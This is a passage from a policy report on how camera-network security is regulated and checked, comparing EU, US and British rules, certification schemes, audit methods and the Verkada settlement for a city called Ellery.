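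A better measure of security is the effort an attacker needs. Once the cameras have passed the 300 entries, Ellery could give five people a night and a small budget each to try to get through a school gate without raising an alert. If one gets through in twenty minutes with a borrowed blanket, the city has found a weakness that thousands of ordinary walks might not have revealed. Five failures would show only that these people didn't find a way in with one night each. The trial doesn't produce a miss rate, so the useful record is what each person tried, how long it took and how close they came, which the city can give to the next five people.

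## Security requirements and how compliance is checked

Ellery's testers can walk through a school gate to test the cameras, but they can't see how the vendor stores its cryptographic keys or who could alter an update before its release. The city relies on rules, and on someone checking compliance, to cover those risks. Four kinds of rule matter for camera networks. Product security law sets conditions for selling a device, and AI law sets conditions for certain uses of recognition software. Purchasing rules restrict what public bodies buy and how they and their suppliers handle data. Voluntary guidance is binding only if a contract refers to it.

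| Rule | Kind | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product security law | The manufacturer for most cameras, then national authorities | Reporting duties in force, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | AI law | The provider, or an outside body for some face matching | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US ban on certain Chinese cameras | Purchasing rule | Suppliers declare, federal buyers check | In force |
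| FBI policy for criminal justice data | Purchasing rule | State and FBI auditors | In force |
| British CAPSS scheme | Purchasing rule | An independent laboratory | Running, optional for vendors |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary guidance | The manufacturer or a laboratory | Published |
| Canadian edge AI guidance | Voluntary guidance | The owner | In effect since July |

### Product security law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product that connects to a network. It treats the manufacturer's cloud service as part of the product if any of the product's functions depend on that service. If Ellery were in the EU, the Act would therefore apply to the management server as well as the cameras. The Act exempts equipment made exclusively for national security or defence, but not ordinary police or traffic cameras.

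The manufacturer first assesses the product's risks, considering where and how customers will use it. The product must then meet whichever of 13 requirements the assessment shows to be relevant. These include secure default settings, access control, encryption of sensitive data, protection of programs and settings against unauthorised changes, and a small attack surface. The manufacturer must also list the software components, test the product regularly and provide free security updates for as long as it expects the product to be in use. That period is at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter.

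A product must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. The Act defines these as flaws that an adversary could use "under practical operational conditions". Thieves have taken down working Flock cameras, so a regulator could reasonably count flaws that require physical access as exploitable.

Manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has affected a product's security. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours and a final report later. The notices go to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected customers. If Flock had sold its Condor cameras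 in the EU under these rules, the open interface would probably have counted as a severe incident. The flaws Gaines reported would not have triggered the 24-hour deadline because nobody was known to have exploited them. A manufacturer does not have to publish details of such flaws until it has issued a fix.

The main requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt unless they are substantially modified, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. A city that receives cameras in November 2027 could therefore still be using exempt equipment in 2037. A substantial modification is one that affects the product's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Adding gun detection to a plate reader would arguably qualify, while an ordinary security patch would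 not. A city buying before the deadline can avoid disputes over what qualifies by writing the requirements into its contract.

Essential Install, a trade publication, reports that the EU's radio equipment rules now require wireless cameras to be protected against unauthorised access before they can be sold.

### Self-assessment for police cameras

The EU Cyber Resilience Act lets manufacturers check the vast majority of products themselves, according to *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Security cameras fall into a stricter category of "important" products. Camera manufacturers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply officially recognised standards or hold a suitable European certificate.

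However, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) limits this category to products that protect consumers "in a residential setting". The category includes front-door cameras and baby monitors but apparently not a camera above a school gate, so the manufacturer of that camera can assess it without outside help. The management server might still need the stricter procedure, because the important products also include software that monitors and configures networked devices. The regulation's examples are routers, servers and printers, and it is unclear whether camera management software would count.

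Many of the standards supporting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are still unfinished. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the first of more than 30 appeared on 18 November. This standard sets general principles for managing security from a product's design to the end of its support. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* (Poireault, 2026) lists drafts for 17 types of product, including smart home security systems but not street cameras. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, expected final versions in December.

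The main legal benefit of following a standard is a presumption that the product complies with the Cyber Resilience Act. Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme* explains that manufacturers gain this benefit only after the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal. The maker of a street camera will probably have to work from the general standard and the Act's broad wording, and decide for itself what an "appropriate level" of security means.

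### AI law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the law classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to resist attempts to change their behaviour. Their instructions must state their accuracy. The article lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It is the only binding rule among the seven that expressly covers adversarial patterns.

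The requirement sets no minimum score. The face-matching software that Essex Police uses performed far better in the laboratory than on the street, so the declared figure a buyer saw would depend largely on the test conditions chosen.

Many public safety cameras probably fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The law's list of high-risk uses includes identifying people remotely by their faces but does not mention plate readers or gun detectors. Article 15 therefore requires face matching systems to be accurate, but may not require the same of a gun detector whose alerts send armed police to a school.

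A provider of face matching can assess its own system if it has fully applied official standards. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment, which a public supervisory authority carries out if the system is meant for the police.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. An amendment in July moved the date to December 2027, and set August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. According to Lupa.cz, the Commission says the delay gives companies time to get the tools to comply, above all technical standards. Vendors do not yet have a complete set of official tests for resistance to printed patterns.

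A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration shows the level of protection Article 15 demands. This condition matters because the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements mentions neither adversarial patterns nor poisoned data. An assessor who checked only passwords, encryption and updates would miss both. Accuracy and robustness need a separate assessment in any case.

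### Purchasing rules

Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 bars American federal agencies from buying certain video surveillance equipment made by Hikvision, Dahua or Hytera, and telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The ban extends to contractors that use such equipment and to purchases with federal grants. A city spending its own money can still buy these cameras unless its state forbids it. Suppliers declare that they comply, but buyers have difficulty verifying this because other companies resell Chinese cameras under their own brands.

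The ban goes by manufacturer, so it excludes a well-maintained Dahua camera but allows a permitted brand's camera that still has its factory password. Attackers got into most of the Dahua cameras in Operation CameraSwarm by guessing passwords, and changing supplier does not fix a weak password. The case for the ban is that a government could force a supplier to send out a malicious update, which no test of today's firmware can rule out.

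The FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy applies to police forces and contractors that handle the bureau's data. It requires multi-factor login, encryption, activity logs, and fingerprint checks for anyone who can see unencrypted data. State and FBI auditors inspect police forces about every three years. They do not certify cameras, so a vendor that advertises a "CJIS-compliant" product is giving its own opinion. Whether the policy applies depends on where the data is. In Ellery, it could apply to a server holding a hotlist that came from FBI files, but not to a camera that only photographs traffic.

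Britain's Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems scheme (CAPSS) gives buyers a catalogue of tested products, covering cameras, video management software, alarms and access control. NPSA's *Cyber Assurance of Physical Security Systems* explains that the scheme exists because a compromised camera or door system can give an attacker a way into the organisation's wider network.

According to NPSA's *CAPSS CSE Buyers Guide* (2025), an independent laboratory checks whether a manufacturer's claimed protections work. The evaluation also covers the manufacturer's development process and its instructions for installers. It ends in a pass or a fail and takes six to twelve months on average.

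A pass has four limits that a buyer could easily overlook:

- The scheme does not test whether a camera detects anything.
- An approved management system may have cameras connected to it that nobody has evaluated.
- An installation that ignores the manufacturer's security instructions does not count as compliant.
- The scheme does not currently evaluate products hosted only in the cloud, so Ellery's vendor could submit its cameras but not its management server.

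Manufacturers may update an approved product, and the laboratory reviews the changes for each two-year extension. After two extensions, the product needs another full evaluation, so its previous one could be about six years old.

EU countries must also ensure that public buyers consider compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, and may set stricter security requirements for particular uses if they are necessary and proportionate. A European city could use these rules to ask for an outside assessment of a camera that its manufacturer is allowed to assess alone.

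### Voluntary guidance

ETSI EN 303 645 is a European security standard for consumer devices, including home cameras. The first three of its 13 groups of provisions ban universal default passwords, call for a way for outsiders to report flaws, and cover software updates. A companion document describes how laboratories should test each provision. Manufacturers of street cameras can choose to follow the standard, but it was written for homes and does not cover whether the recognition model can be fooled.

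The password provision would have blocked Mirai's main way in, but it would not have protected the eleven Dahua cameras that shared a password after installation, because that password was not set at the factory.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's guidance on edge AI asks organisations that run the devices to keep a list of components for each AI model, recording where it came from and which version is running. It also asks them to test regularly with spoofed sensor data, malicious configuration changes and deceptive inputs. When they retire a device, they should destroy its encryption keys so that nobody can read the stored model or data. This would matter if one of Ellery's cameras were sold second-hand, like the one Gaines bought.

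Nobody checks whether owners follow this advice, and the Centre calls it a baseline that sensitive systems may need to exceed. Ellery could make the advice binding on its vendor by copying the relevant parts into the contract.

### Four ways of producing evidence

Each method of checking finds different faults. One possible fault is that all 200 of Ellery's cameras store the same secret key, so a thief who opens one can unlock the rest.

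| Method | What happens | Would it reveal the shared key? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The manufacturer assesses its own product and signs a statement | Only if the manufacturer looks for shared keys and treats them as a fault |
| Laboratory evaluation | Independent testers compare the product with written requirements | Yes, if the requirements cover keys and the testers compare two cameras or read the design |
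| Company audit | Auditors examine policies, records and working practices | Probably not |
| Penetration test | Hired specialists try to break in, within agreed limits | Probably, if the contract lets them open the cameras |

A manufacturer that self-declares compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act must compile a technical file containing the design, the risk assessment and the test reports, and keep it for at least ten years. Authorities can demand to see the file. Customers receive only the declaration, which identifies the product and any standards the manufacturer applied but contains no test results. Ellery could ask for the risk assessment and test reports when it invites bids. A vendor that complies with the Act would already have them, so providing them would take little work.

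A laboratory gives every product the same test, which makes results comparable, but it can miss an attack that isn't on its list. Penetration testers can follow unexpected leads, but their results depend on their skill, the time available and the limits in the contract, and there is usually no pass mark. The public may see only a summary, as with Flock's test. According to Security Management, Axis Communications ran regular penetration tests and had a formal process for secure development, yet Claroty still found four flaws in Axis's software.

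### What a company certificate covers

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security within an organisation. Auditors use interviews and samples of records to check that the company assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, controls access and corrects problems. The company chooses which services, teams and offices to include, and the certificate states that scope.

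Auditors do not have to open a camera. A company could hold a valid certificate while its cameras store an unencrypted key, ship with a debugging connection switched on, or fail to detect half the people who walk past at dusk. SOC 2, a common American audit report, has the same limit. A Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period.

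These documents are more useful for judging a vendor's cloud service, because they can cover who has administrator access and whether former employees' accounts still work. Ellery should ask for the scope statement and check whether it includes firmware development, update signing and the management server. If it leaves them out, the certificate may cover little more than the vendor's office computers.

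### The Verkada order

Verkada is an American company that sells cameras its customers manage through its online platform. It sold more than 240,000 between 2019 and 2021 to businesses including schools and medical facilities, according to Data Protection Report (2024). The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Verkada's poor security practices had allowed a hacker to access customers' cameras. The agency announced a proposed settlement on 30 August 2024, and Verkada neither admitted nor denied the claims.

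The order requires Verkada to set up a comprehensive security programme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, which filed the case, the company must also undergo regular outside assessments and may not misrepresent its security practices. Verkada agreed to pay a $2.95 million penalty, but this was for its marketing emails. The security company Duo reports that Verkada stressed it paid no fine for the security incident.

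The government brought the case under American law prohibiting unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act on the company's conduct and its promises to customers without relying on a technical standard for cameras. That law covers any kind of security failure, but the government can usually act only after the harm has happened. The settlement came more than three years after the 2021 breach.

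Verkada defended itself by citing SOC 2 reports from 2021 and 2022 and an ISO 27001 certificate from 2024. Company audits are a sensible response to the complaint, which blamed the company's own practices, but they would be a poor way to find out whether a thief could copy the recognition model from one of its cameras.

### Whether outside testing should be compulsory

The main argument for compulsory testing is that buyers can't judge security themselves. Ellery can compare prices and picture quality, but not the way two vendors store their keys. A vendor that spends money on better protection has trouble proving it and may lose the contract to a cheaper, more careless rival. Testing once for all buyers is also efficient. If an evaluation cost $200,000 and 100 cities bought the camera, each city's share would be $2,000, whereas 100 separate evaluations would cost $20 million. (These prices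 are invented, but the saving works the same way at any price.)

The main objections to mandatory testing are cost and delay. A camera with monthly firmware updates would go through six to twelve versions during an average CAPSS evaluation. Requiring a new test before every update would leave known flaws open for months, but without that requirement the certificate would describe an old version. A small vendor would have to spread the same fee over fewer sales. There may be too few assessors. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, EU countries must aim to have enough assessment bodies by 11 December 2026 so that shortages don't keep products off the market. Buyers may also read too much into a pass, for example by assuming that a CAPSS-approved camera is good at detecting people.

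CAPSS reduces the delay by encouraging manufacturers to install security fixes immediately and reviewing the changes later. This compromise is reasonable for ordinary firmware but would be weaker for a new recognition model, which can change what the camera misses without changing any of its security functions.

Who chooses and pays the testers also affects how far a buyer can trust the result. EU rules bar assessment bodies from designing, selling or advising on the products they assess. The manufacturer still pays them, but these restrictions leave them with less reason to please it than a consultancy hoping for repeat business would have.

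Compulsory testing is most justified for management servers and update systems, because they can affect every camera and buyers can't test them without the vendor's permission. Existing rules focus elsewhere. CAPSS does not evaluate cloud-only products, and the EU's stricter category for cameras covers those in homes. Regulators could require an outside test of the server and accept a self-declaration with published test reports for the cameras. This would cost less than testing everything and would cover the part that can do the most damage.

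### Which rules cover which failures

In the table, a rule "covers" a problem if it sets a requirement that addresses the problem, whether or not a given camera complies. EU rules apply only to products sold in the EU, and most of their requirements have not yet taken effect.

| Attack or failure | Rules that cover it | Test that would reveal it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or turned lens | None specifically | Cover a camera and time the alert | No rule among the seven sets a time limit for noticing |
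| Radio interference or laser light | Electromagnetic standards, for accidental interference only | Aim a transmitter or light at a spare camera in a shielded room | No test of deliberate interference |
| Replayed or altered video | Cyber Resilience Act | Replay an old recording on a test network | No explicit duty to sign video at the camera |
| Adversarial pattern | AI Act for high-risk systems; Canadian guidance | Let testers design a pattern against the current model | Plate readers and gun detectors probably fall outside the AI Act; no pass mark |
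| Stolen camera | Cyber Resilience Act; CAPSS | Open two cameras and compare their keys | Most manufacturers may assess themselves; older cameras are exempt |
| Altered model in memory | Canadian guidance; Cyber Resilience Act in general terms | Corrupt the model on a spare camera and see whether it reports a fault | Only the guidance asks for continuous checks |
| Poisoned data or backdoor | AI Act for high-risk systems; Canadian guidance | Check the origin of the data and compare old and new models | No test reliably finds an unknown trigger |
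| Weak password or open interface | Cyber Resilience Act; CAPSS; EN 303 645 | Scan the city's addresses from outside | Installers can undo safe factory settings |
| Break-in at the management server | Cyber Resilience Act; CAPSS for software on the customer's premises | Penetration test that includes the cloud | CAPSS does not evaluate cloud-only products |
| Stolen login or misuse by staff | FBI policy, where its data is involved | Review searches and logins every month | Audits are years apart |
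| Misses, false alarms and misread plates | AI Act for high-risk systems; IEC 62676 for tasks such as intrusion detection | Staged trials at the real sites | No standard among these for gun detection or plate reading |
| Outdated hotlist or overlooked cancellation | No product rule | Send test alerts and follow them to the officer in the street | Certificates cover products and companies, not a city's whole response |
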